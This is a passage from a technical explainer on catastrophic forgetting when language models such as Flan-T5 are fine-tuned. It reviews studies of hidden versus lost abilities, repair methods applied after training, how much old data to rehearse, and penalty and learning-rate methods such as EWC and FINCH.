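Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task. In the experiment with invented people, the first 150 training steps changed the weights in nearly the same subspace as the original question training, while later steps changed them in a very different one. They infer that the early steps undid what the model had learned about answering the original questions. Both sets of questions had the same form, so a switch to a new answer format can't be the whole explanation.

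### A shared shift and a slow drift

Palit and colleagues used similar invented biographies to investigate what hides the facts. They trained a small transformer on two groups of people, A and B, whose answers came from separate halves of the possible answers. For instance, if an employer appeared in group A, no one in group B worked there. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of group A only declined slowly.

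To separate the two processes, the researchers split the change in the model's token scores for each old fact $a$ into two parts:

$$
z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t)
$$

Here $z_a(t)$ contains the scores after $t$ steps of fine-tuning, $c(t)$ is the average change over all of group A's facts of the same kind, and $v_a(t)$ is the change specific to this fact. Subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

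Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a score of 8, "Rome" 5 and "positive" 2. Fine-tuning on film reviews then adds 10 to the score of "positive" on every question. The model now answers "positive", but "Paris" still leads "Rome" by 3, so subtracting the 10 restores the right answer. If training has also lowered the score of "Paris" by 4 on this question, the same subtraction leaves "Rome" in front, and the model has lost the correct answer.

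The recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales the model's internal state to a fixed size. When the shared shift grows, it leaves less room for the part of the state that identifies an individual fact. In a simplified model, the size $s$ of the shift changes at a rate proportional to

$$
\sigma\gamma_{\text{shared}}-s\,\gamma_{\text{individual}}
$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the individual part, and the two $\gamma$ terms measure how much each part favours the correct answers to the new questions. At first the individual parts point to wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{individual}}$ is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts, $\gamma_{\text{individual}}$ becomes positive and the shift shrinks again, which uncovers the old facts.

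The shift does not always reverse. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they were about real products and their manufacturers, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. The researchers suggest that the type of product gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift keeps helping and training doesn't remove it. This explanation is tentative because the two datasets also differ in other ways.

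But most of the facts were still recoverable in both cases. Removing the largest direction of the fine-tuning change from each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of equal size had no effect. Removing the largest direction also reduced recall of the new facts, and it did not undo the slow decline.

An ordinary classification task is probably closer to the case of the products than to that of the invented people, because its input, such as a film review, contains clues to the label. If so, the old abilities might stay hidden for as long as training continues. This is speculative, since Palit and colleagues studied only factual recall.

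### Knowledge that does not come back

The slow decline suggests that a long enough training run erases knowledge. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested this for instruction tuning by trying to turn an instruction-tuned model back into a pretrained one. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on Alpaca for ten passes. They then retrained checkpoints from different stages on about 40,000 web passages, with as many tokens as one pass through Alpaca. They chose passages that a LLaMA model already predicted well, to avoid teaching new knowledge.

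The retraining restored the models' predictions of web text to about their original quality. But it restored scores on MMLU and ARC, which test knowledge, to their original level or above only for the early checkpoints. Scores no longer recovered fully once the 7-billion-parameter model had gone through about four passes of instruction tuning, or the 13-billion-parameter model about two. Zhang and colleagues call the early, reversible stage "pseudo forgetting" and the later one "actual forgetting".

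They suggest that the later losses come from overconfidence and from memorising the training data, both of which increased with more passes. The timing fits, but they did not test whether the losses would still occur if the model trained for just as long without memorising. They also conclude that larger models are more prone to actual forgetting, but two sizes are limited evidence for this.

The losses were small. All the MMLU scores for the 7-billion-parameter model were between about 41% and 47%, so the boundary between the stages depends on differences of a few points. More retraining, or a different kind, might have recovered more of the lost ability. The extra web text might also have improved the original model, so it would be fairer to compare against the original model after the same retraining.

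This experiment concerns the knowledge that a pretrained model loses in instruction tuning, whereas task fine-tuning threatens the abilities that instruction tuning added. The number of passes therefore doesn't carry over to Flan-T5. Still, the result agrees with the slow declines in the other two studies. Zheng and colleagues' recoverable accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 96%, and Palit and colleagues' correction worked less well the longer training continued.

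### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Two methods from 2026 try to restore old abilities while keeping the new one. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, work only with the starting and fine-tuned weights. For each weight matrix, they use singular value decomposition to split the change into separate directions $u_i v_i^{\top}$, each with a size $s_i$. They treat the few large directions as what the model learned for the target task and the many small ones as noise left by training. Their repair keeps only the directions larger than a threshold $\tau$:

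$$
W_{\text{repaired}}=W_{\text{start}}+\sum_{s_i>\tau}s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}
$$

For a square matrix, $\tau$ is about 2.86 times the median size. The method needs no data or further training and takes minutes on one GPU.

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested every fine-tuned model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points. The repair recovered on average 80.9% of each loss and kept 97.3% of the target-task score. In the most extreme case, training Qwen on medical questions cut its GSM8K accuracy from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair recovered 87.6% of that loss, which implies a score of about 82%.

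The method also removed some of the benefits of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had raised 55 of the 126 scores by at least 3 points, and the repaired models kept 73.1% of those gains on average. The method can fail when a useful change is spread over many small directions, because it deletes them all.

The noise explanation is less certain than the results. Abro and Tahir also tried a plain weighted average of the starting and fine-tuned weights, which treats large and small directions alike. It recovered 76.3% of the losses and kept 97.5% of the target-task score, but only 55.8% of the other gains. Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the largest direction, which Abro and Tahir's size-based method would normally keep. Harmful changes are therefore unlikely to be confined to the small directions.

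The other method, *HyperRepair*, leaves the fine-tuned weights alone and adds a small side network. Tang and colleagues train one such network for each of several fine-tuned models, using general questions with correct answers. The side network reads the main model's internal states and corrects the last one before the model chooses a token:

$$
h_{\text{repaired}}=h+\lambda(x)\,h_{\text{side}}
$$

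The gate $\lambda(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the prompt $x$. Training pushes it towards 1 for general prompts and towards 0 for prompts from the target task, where the fine-tuned model's answers should stay the same. A second network then learns to generate the side network's weights. Its input is the average changes that fine-tuning made to the main model's internal states on 150 general prompts. It can produce a repair for a newly fine-tuned model without any more training.

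On three target tasks that the generator had not trained on, the repaired models reached 93.4% of their starting average on general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of their target-task scores. The headline figure flatters the repair, because the same models averaged about 82% of their starting scores without it. The individual scores are more informative. These are for models fine-tuned on SNIPS, which asks for the intent behind a voice command:

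| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (MATH) | 39.3 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Programming (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 1.8 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Programming (MBPP) | 63.8 | 0.0 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics (MATH) | 19.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming (HumanEval) | 36.6 | 12.2 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming (MBPP) | 47.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 |

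Qwen regained most of its mathematics score, but less than two-thirds of its score on one programming test and about a third on the other. The side network has fewer than 10 million parameters, so it is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics itself. It more probably helped the main model use skills it still had. But the side network also adds some ability, because a repaired Qwen model scored 65.4% on one multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 51.4% before fine-tuning. Some of the "recovered" performance may therefore be new learning.

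The two repairs also can't establish that the fine-tuned model kept its old abilities. Abro and Tahir add part of the fine-tuning change back to the starting weights, which still contain all of those abilities. Returning fully to the starting checkpoint would recover everything without showing what the fine-tuned weights contain. The repairs do show that much of the harm can be separated from the gain on the target task, which is what a developer usually needs to know.

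Han and colleagues had much less success with a narrower edit, which reversed drift in the output embeddings after their models had been trained on Korean text. Preventing this drift during training had avoided much of the forgetting. But when they removed varying amounts of the drift shared by the embeddings of absent tokens, the best setting reversed only 0.7% to 4.6% of the forgetting in three models. Removing all of the shared drift erased 8% to 19% of the gains from training in two of the models and more than the entire gain in the third.

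They think the edit failed because the embeddings had also changed in ways that compensated for the shared drift. Removing those other changes instead of the drift made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as large, which supports this explanation. A cause of forgetting may therefore be hard to reverse after training even if it is easy to block during training. But the edit altered only one part of the network, so its failure does not show that the old English and programming abilities were gone.

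### Testing a particular model

The losses that look most recoverable are those of answer format and task recognition, where a model has the knowledge but responds as if to a different task. Facts and skills look harder to recover after long training, as in Zhang and colleagues' later checkpoints. The partial return of programming in *HyperRepair* may be another example, or the repair may have been too weak. None of these recovery experiments used Flan-T5, so how much of its loss is hidden remains an open question. A developer can investigate a particular model in four steps:

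1. **Read the outputs.** Count how many answers to the old task are invalid, and note whether they resemble answers to the target task.
2. **Rank the allowed answers.** Scoring them by probability helps to separate a lost format from a lost skill.
3. **Change the prompt.** Try a full instruction, a list of the options and a few worked examples, on both the fine-tuned model and the starting checkpoint.
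4. **Retrain a copy briefly.** Use a small set of old examples that doesn't overlap with the test, and measure how quickly the score returns.

The last step needs a control, because a model can also learn a simple task from scratch. For Flan-T5, a suitable control is its pretrained model, LM-adapted T5, in the same size. If the fine-tuned Flan-T5 takes $n_{\text{tuned}}$ steps to regain its old score and T5 takes $n_{\text{T5}}$ steps to reach it, the saving is

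$$
1-\frac{n_{\text{tuned}}}{n_{\text{T5}}}
$$

If the fine-tuned Flan-T5 needs 50 steps to relearn a task that T5 needs 1,000 steps to learn, the saving is 95%, and most of what instruction tuning contributed to that task has probably survived. A saving near zero would suggest that it has not. Testing the retrained copy on other old tasks is also worthwhile. If a few entailment examples also bring back translation, the model has probably regained a general ability to follow instructions, since those examples can't have taught it to translate.

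## How much old data must be rehearsed?

Retraining on old examples can bring back an ability that a model has lost. Rehearsal includes such examples from the start. For a sequence of tasks, Scialom and colleagues write the training data for task $i$ as

$$
D_i^r = D_i\,\cup\,\bigcup_{j=1}^{i-1} r\,D_j
$$

where $D_i$ is the new dataset and $r\,D_j$ is a sample containing a fraction $r$ of an earlier one. Setting $r=0$ means no rehearsal, and $r=1$ means training on all the old data again.

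A small $r$ does not always mean that old examples are a small share of the training data. If dataset $j$ has $N_j$ examples, their share is

$$
p=\frac{r\sum_{j<i}N_j}{N_i+r\sum_{j<i}N_j}
$$

Scialom and colleagues count 100,000 examples for each of the 50 datasets in T0's instruction tuning, so $r=1\%$ keeps 1,000 from each. If all 50 datasets contribute, the model trains on 50,000 old examples alongside 100,000 new ones, and the old data make up a third of the mixture. Even at $r=0.25\%$, they make up 11%. Other researchers use "1%" to mean the share $p$ itself, which is much less rehearsal.

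Methods also differ in where the old examples come from. With a fixed buffer, the developer saves a small sample before the new training and reuses it throughout. Batch mixing sets a ratio of new to old examples in every batch and can draw on all the old data. If the old data are unavailable, the model can generate substitutes.

### One percent rehearsal in T0

Scialom and colleagues first trained the 3-billion-parameter T0 on each of three writing tasks separately: simplifying text, writing headlines that contain a given word, and writing haiku. Without rehearsal, the model catastrophically forgot its held-out tasks. With $r=0.25\%$ rehearsal, its scores on them were almost stable, and with $r=1\%$ they did not change. The amount of rehearsal did not visibly affect how well the model learned the new task.

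They then trained both sizes of T0 on eight new tasks in sequence, with $r=1\%$:

| Test | T0 3B | T0 11B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 held-in datasets (word overlap with the correct answer) | 49.8 → 47.9 | 54.2 → 53.7 |
| 12 held-out datasets (accuracy) | 48.2 → 46.6 | 65.6 → 64.4 |
| Headlines with the given word in the right place | 32.2 → 77.5 | 35.9 → 85.5 |
| Haiku (combined score for form and content) | 34.2 → 60.4 | 31.6 → 65.8 |

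The result on held-out tasks matters most for a model like Flan-T5, because the rehearsal data contained no examples of those tasks. Rehearsing some instructions apparently preserved the model's ability to follow others.

The evidence is stronger for the larger model. The held-out tests required an exact match, but most have only two to four possible answers, so guessing among valid answers would score roughly 40%. The 3-billion-parameter model started not far above that level, so its result mainly shows that it kept giving valid answers. The 11-billion-parameter model started with much higher accuracy and kept nearly all of it.

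Scores fluctuated more during the sequence than these totals show. When the smaller model learned to write questions, its score on one simplification test fell from 79.7 to 65.2, even though it was also rehearsing simplification. The score recovered to 78.0 by the end of the sequence. Reversing the task order made little difference to the outcome, with a final held-out accuracy of 48.8%.

Scialom and colleagues also tested LAMOL, an older method in which the model generates its own examples of earlier tasks. Starting from the same 3-billion-parameter T0, LAMOL reached only 33.6% on the held-out tasks. But it also scored below the starting checkpoint on the last task in the sequence, writing tweets in a given person's style. The model was not trained on anything after that task, so it must have failed to learn it rather than forgotten it. LAMOL therefore failed generally in this setting, and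 the comparison provides little evidence about whether real examples work better than generated ones.

To find out why so little rehearsal was enough, Scialom and colleagues repeated the sequence with three models that lacked T0's instruction tuning: a 3-billion-parameter T5, the much smaller T5-small, and a 3-billion-parameter network with random initial weights. Both T5 models kept most of what they learned. T5-small, for example, scored 53.4 on haiku after training on haiku alone and 51.8 at the end of the sequence. The researchers conclude that the ability to learn tasks in sequence comes from pretraining, not from size or instruction tuning.

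The results for T5-small suggest that rehearsal can work without a large model. It is less clear that pretraining is what makes it work, because the randomly initialized network never learned the tasks well. Its haiku score was 9.6 even after training on haiku alone, so it had little to forget. The T5 checkpoint linked in the paper is also the original version, whose pretraining included supervised tasks, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of pretraining and multitask training. These runs also measured only the eight new tasks, not the held-out tasks that T0 had retained.

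### Mixing ratios for Flan-T5

Reynolds tested batch mixing on Flan-T5-Base, the model that lost its entailment skill when he trained it on equations alone. He combined equations and entailment examples in every training step, in ratios from 1:1 to 15:1:

| Equations : entailment | Share of entailment examples | Equation accuracy | Entailment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | – | 3.1% | 81.0% |
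| Equations only | 0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 15:1 | 6.2% | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| 7:1 | 12.5% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| 3:1 | 25% | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 12.0% | 86.2% |

Every mixture prevented the collapse, and none lowered the score on equations by more than 0.3 points. With one run per ratio, a difference that small could be due to chance.

The 15:1 mixture, which Reynolds calls "minimal" exposure at 6.2%, still included about 78,500 entailment examples over the three passes through the equations. He tried no smaller share, so the minimum for this model could be far lower. The mixtures also took longer to train because he kept the number of equations fixed. The 1:1 run needed about 9,200 steps, twice as many as training on equations alone.

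A more serious limitation is that entailment was both the rehearsed task and the only test of what the model had kept. After training on each of the four mixtures, the model scored higher on entailment than the starting checkpoint did, so it was learning entailment as well as remembering it. Flan-T5 may have lost every other ability in these runs, including translation and summarising. mT5 lost German translation and summarising when Wang and colleagues trained it on entailment and French translation together. A developer who wants to keep general abilities should rehearse many tasks and test on others, as Scialom and colleagues did.

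### Why a small share can be enough

The earlier example with two weights helps to explain these results. Training on task A alone moved the weights from (1, 0) to (2, 1) and ruined task B, although (1, 2) would have solved both. Rehearsal adds B's loss with some weight $\lambda$:

$$
L=\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2-3)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1-1)^2
$$

Neither term can be negative, and both are zero only at (1, 2), so that point is the only minimum for any positive $\lambda$, however small. With $\lambda=0$, every point on the line $w_1+w_2=3$ is a minimum, and training stops at the first one it reaches.

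The size of $\lambda$ still affects the path and the speed. These figures are for gradient descent from (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1:

| Weight $\lambda$ on task B | Highest loss on B during training | Steps until B's loss is back below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Never |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | About 3,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | About 400 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 48 |

With a very small rehearsal weight, the model first forgets B almost completely and then slowly relearns it. A developer who stopped after 100 steps would conclude that rehearsal had failed. Real models have far more parameters, so they may be able to learn both tasks while avoiding most of this temporary forgetting.

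No amount of rehearsal can fully protect B if the tasks have no joint solution. Suppose B needs $w_1+w_2=1$ while A still needs $w_1+w_2=3$. Training on both then ends at

$$
w_1+w_2=\frac{3+\lambda}{1+\lambda}
$$

With $\lambda=1$ the sum is 2 and each task has a loss of 0.5. With $\lambda=0.1$ the loss is only 0.02 on A but 1.65 on B. The rehearsal weight now determines which task has the higher loss. Marek and colleagues' small, heavily pretrained model had the same trade-off between Spanish and English. Contradictory data, such as old and new examples with different answers to the same prompt, would have a similar effect in a model of any size.

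### A scaling law for the share of old text

The most systematic measurements of the share $p$ come from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 other kinds of text while mixing in between 0% and 5% of the pretraining data. Across 1,500 runs, the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning closely followed

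$$
L_{\text{pt}}=L_{\text{pt}}^{0}+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}}+E
$$

Here $L_{\text{pt}}^{0}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of distinct tokens in the target data and $N$ is the number of parameters. The constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the kind of text. Forgetting decreases with model size and increases with the amount of target data, because more data makes training take longer to reach its best point. Rehearsal has the same effect on forgetting as multiplying the model's size by $1+Bp$.

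Rehearsal therefore divides the middle term by $(1+Bp)^{\alpha}$. For a set of mathematics problems, $B$ is 9,135 and $\alpha$ is 0.74, so a 1% share of old data divides the term by about 28. For Wikipedia, $B$ is 287 and $\alpha$ is 0.53, so the same share only halves it. Wikipedia resembles the pretraining text and causes less forgetting even without rehearsal. Rehearsal thus helps most when the target data are unlike the old data.

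Bethune and colleagues recommend 1% old data as a rule of thumb, since it prevented most of the forgetting while barely raising the target loss. In one run, this was about 600,000 old tokens out of 59 million. The old text must also be varied. When the researchers limited its supply, models trained on a lot of target data saw the same old passages many times, overfitted to them and forgot more. A fixed buffer can therefore be too small even if it supplies the right share of each batch.

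The rule may not hold for Flan-T5, because the models in this study had no instruction tuning and the study measured forgetting only as loss on web text. A model could still predict web text well but no longer answer in the format the prompt requests. The 1% shares in this study are also much smaller than the estimated third in T0's mixture, and no experiment has tested whether such a small share would protect T0's held-out tasks.

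### When the original data are closed

Old examples are easy to get for Flan-T5 because Google published the Flan collection, which a developer can sample. Most companies that release instruction-tuned models do not publish their post-training data. NVIDIA is an exception with its open model Nemotron 3 Super. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting that model with a mixture of its original post-training data and new examples written by the unmodified model. The generated examples can target particular abilities, such as chat or reasoning.

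Another option is to rehearse a public dataset that resembles the missing one. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites and mixed in OpenHermes or UltraChat, two public sets of instructions and conversations. This raised accuracy on the target task by up to 4.5%. In controlled experiments with 150-million-parameter models, rehearsing web text lowered the target loss by as much as training on up to 1.87 times as much target data would have. These results suggest that rehearsal need not harm performance on the new task, but the study did not measure how much the models forgot.

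Kotha and Liang also give the increase in training time. If a fraction $\rho$ of the steps goes to old data, covering the same target data takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps. Using 1% old data therefore adds about 1% more steps, while using 50% doubles the number of steps.

Rehearsing on substitute data can also make forgetting worse. Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog while rehearsing on the public pretraining data of a different model, OLMo 3. With the ordinary next-token loss, the model forgot more than it did without rehearsal. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn another unfamiliar distribution. When they instead penalized the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint's predictions, rehearsing on the same text prevented almost all the forgetting. This penalty only discourages the model from changing its predictions, so the text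 need not match the original training data. However, it requires running a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint on the rehearsal text.

### Rehearsing on generated text

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, generate the rehearsal data in three steps:

1. The pretrained model reads two examples of an old task and writes a new one. Huang and colleagues use the pretrained model because fine-tuning can damage the ability to learn from examples in a prompt.
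2. The latest fine-tuned model replaces the answer with its own, since the pretrained model's answers are often poor.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the results into 20 groups, and the examples nearest the centre of each group become the rehearsal data.

They tested the method on five tasks in sequence with 2,000 training examples each, using LoRA. These are the final average scores, which measure overlap with the correct answers:

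| Rehearsal data | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 32.3 | 32.8 |
| 1% of the real examples | 49.7 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| 10% of the real examples | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.6 |
| Generated examples | 52.2 | 52.6 | 52.2 |
| No sequence: all tasks trained together | 53.1 | 52.8 | 52.8 |

Rehearsing 20 real examples per task (1% of the data) prevented most of the forgetting, and rehearsing 200 (10%) added less than a point. Rehearsing 200 generated examples per task worked better than rehearsing 200 real ones, so the advantage doesn't come from using more examples. The method still used 1% of the real data as examples to imitate when generating new ones, although examples of the same tasks from outside the training data worked about as well.

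The advantage may come from the answers. Huang and colleagues also found that rehearsal with real questions worked better when the latest model rewrote the answers. A model already assigns a high probability to its own answers, so training on them changes it little. A developer could do the same for Flan-T5 by sampling inputs from the Flan collection and recording the starting checkpoint's outputs before fine-tuning.

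A second experiment tested abilities outside the five tasks. Without rehearsal, Alpaca's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in following instructions fell from 21.1% to 8.8%, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 41.0% to 34.1%. With rehearsal on generated instructions, they fell only to 19.7% and 37.1%. Rehearsal thus prevented almost nine-tenths of the loss in instruction following but less than half of the loss on MMLU. Rehearsing 10% of Alpaca's real data gave similar results (20.1% and 36.4%). Rehearsing instruction data apparently preserves the way a model responds better than it preserves the model's knowledge.

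Marek and colleagues use no examples or prompts. They give the model only the special token that marks the start of a text and let it continue. Although it is instruction-tuned, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct then writes text like its pretraining data, such as the opening of a medical abstract or a computer program. With the KL penalty, this text worked as well as the OLMo 3 data at preserving scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. But the researchers did not test instruction following, which this kind of text rarely involves. The method also doesn't transfer directly to Flan-T5, whose encoder needs an input text.

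*InstructReplay* (2026) compares several kinds of rehearsal data, with equal token budgets, while models learn new facts. In one setting with the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, rehearsing text generated from a start token gave a forgetting score of 7.5, compared with 11.5 for reference data. Like the work of Huang and colleagues, this result suggests that real data are not always the best choice.

### Choosing what to rehearse, and when

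Random sampling treats all old examples alike, although the model may not be at risk of forgetting most of them. *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning* (Bai, Hsieh et al., 2024) prioritizes examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Finding them requires running the model on candidate examples, which takes about a third as much computation per example as training. A method that checks two candidates for each one it keeps can therefore rehearse only about 60% as many examples as random sampling with the same computation.

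Bai and colleagues avoid this cost with a method called mix-cd. They divide the old data into groups, for example by language or by how difficult the old model found each example. Training on a rehearsal example already reveals whether the model still gets it right, so for each group $k$ they keep a running count of the examples rehearsed, $n_k$, and of those the model had forgotten, $u_k$. The estimated rate of forgetting is

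$$
\hat{\alpha}_k=\frac{u_k}{n_k}
$$

and groups with higher rates get more rehearsal. The method needs the old model's predictions on the old data, which a developer must save or compute once. It found at least twice as many forgotten examples as random sampling did, and gave a better balance between old and new tasks in classification, question answering and translation. The more expensive selection methods they tested did no better than random sampling. All these experiments used small models, and none of the models was a general instruction follower.

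Timing is another choice. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, borrow the idea of spaced repetition from research on human memory. Their method rehearses often at first and then at widening intervals:

$$
\Delta t^{(k+1)}=\Delta t^{(k)}\left(1+\eta\,e^{-\rho k}\right)
$$

where $\Delta t^{(k)}$ is the number of steps before the $k$-th rehearsal, and $\eta$ and $\rho$ control how quickly the gaps grow. It also estimates how well the model remembers each old example, based on its loss and the time since its last rehearsal, and picks weakly remembered examples more often.

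On a sequence of 11 tasks, Qwen2.5-7B finished with an average score of about 67% without rehearsal, 71% with rehearsal at fixed intervals and 75% with MSSR. MSSR's largest gain over fixed intervals was on ARC, a set of school science questions, where it raised accuracy from 43.2% to 56.9%. MSSR took 5% more time and 6% more memory than rehearsal at fixed intervals. In a shorter sequence of three datasets, where the same model forgot little, rehearsal at fixed intervals added 0.7 points and MSSR added 2.4.

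Some of MSSR's benefit may not come from reduced forgetting, because in the long sequence it also beat fixed rehearsal by 11 points on mathematics problems near the end, which the model had little time to forget. Lu and colleagues used the same random seed for every method and do not report how much results vary between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. For a single round of fine-tuning on one task, random rehearsal from a broad set of old tasks is the simplest place to start. In Huang and colleagues' five-task sequences, randomly chosen examples were enough to prevent most of the forgetting.

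## What can be done without the old data?

Rehearsal needs old examples or a way to generate substitutes. Other methods work without old data by limiting how far training moves the model or by changing the outputs it learns from. Sharpness-aware training and the larger $\epsilon$ for output embeddings also need no old data.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, compared several of these methods directly. They taught Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B facts about 200 invented authors, then measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them. They also recorded the average change, in points, on four tests of common sense, general knowledge and instruction following:

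| Method | Qwen, new facts | Qwen, general tests | Llama, new facts | Llama, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 53.5 | – | 52.8 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Lower learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| L2 penalty | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Averaging with the starting weights | 82.5 | −15.7 | 80.8 | −20.2 |
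| FINCH (their own method) | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The results for each competing method come from the checkpoint with the best validation score on the new facts. This choice favours learning over retention, so a developer who accepts a slightly lower score on the new facts might see less forgetting than reported here.

### Penalties for changing the model

An L2 penalty adds a cost for moving any weight away from its starting value $\theta_{0,j}$:

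$$
L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j\left(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j}\right)^2
$$

In the comparison above, it reduced forgetting by 44% in Qwen and 29% in Llama, with almost no loss in learning the new facts. But it treats all weights alike, even though old tasks depend on some far more than others.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each weight its own penalty:

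$$
L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\left(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j}\right)^2,\qquad
F_j=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^2\right]
$$

The average is over old inputs $x$ and the starting checkpoint's own outputs $y$. The Fisher weight $F_j$ is large if a small change in weight $j$ would strongly alter the model's predictions on old inputs, and zero if the change would not affect them.

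In the earlier example with two weights, task B needs $w_1=1$ and doesn't use $w_2$, so the Fisher weights are 1 and 0. EWC penalizes only changes to $w_1$, and training on task A ends at (1, 2), which solves both tasks. An L2 penalty with $\lambda=1$ penalizes changes to both weights, so training ends at about (1.67, 0.67), with a loss of 0.22 on each task.

EWC is hard to apply to a large model. Computing the Fisher weights requires old inputs, and a developer who has those could simply train on them again. EWC also requires storing a starting value and a Fisher weight for every parameter. For Flan-T5 XXL, that is 22 billion extra numbers, or 44 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

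The formula also ignores interactions between weights. If task B needed $w_1-w_2=1$ instead, raising both weights equally would do no harm, but EWC would still penalize it. In a large network, where many weights act together, EWC could therefore block useful changes and permit damaging ones.

Two experiments with small networks give little reason to use EWC despite these drawbacks. Kleiman and colleagues trained a network on even digits and then on odd ones, and the plain L2 penalty balanced the two tasks better than EWC did. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested which measures of change predict forgetting in an image classifier. Fisher-weighted change in the weights explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence from the starting model's predictions explained 96%.

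That result favours penalizing changes in the model's predictions instead of its weights:

$$
L(\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]
$$

The choice of text $x$ matters. Marek and colleagues used general text and prevented almost all the forgetting in a small Llama model. A penalty computed on the target task's own prompts would oppose the changes the model has to learn. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on those prompts, and it predicted forgetting of other tasks. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in their language models, less than in the small network.

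The same divergence can harm a smaller model more than a larger one. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that after training on GSM8K, models scored lower on safety and helpfulness the further their predictions had moved from those they made before training, but larger models' scores fell less.

### Smaller or better-timed steps

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest remedy, but how much it limits learning depends on the task. In Prashant and colleagues' comparison, it prevented most of the forgetting but also more than half of Qwen's learning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that training at a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting but never reached the same target accuracy, even with five times as many passes through the data.

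The drawback was much smaller when Kleiman and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on four text-classification tasks in a row. Their averaging method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10.3 points when both used the same learning rate, but by only about 1 point when each used its best rate, which for ordinary fine-tuning was half the shared rate. Classifying news topics probably requires less new knowledge than memorising facts about invented people, so small updates may be enough.

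Stopping early has a similar drawback because it limits learning as well as forgetting. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL, most of the forgetting came before the learning.

FINCH, which Prashant and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead varies the learning rate during training. It is based on an upper limit on how much the loss on old tasks can rise in step $i$:

$$
\Delta L_{\text{old}}\le C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{L_i}+C_2\,\eta_i^2L_i
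$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate, $L_i$ is the loss on the current batch, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the target's, and the square root of the loss limits that gap. The size of the gradient and the learning rate together limit how much one update can change the model's predictions on old inputs.

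To keep the first term constant, FINCH sets

$$
\eta_i=\min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L_i+\varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right)
$$

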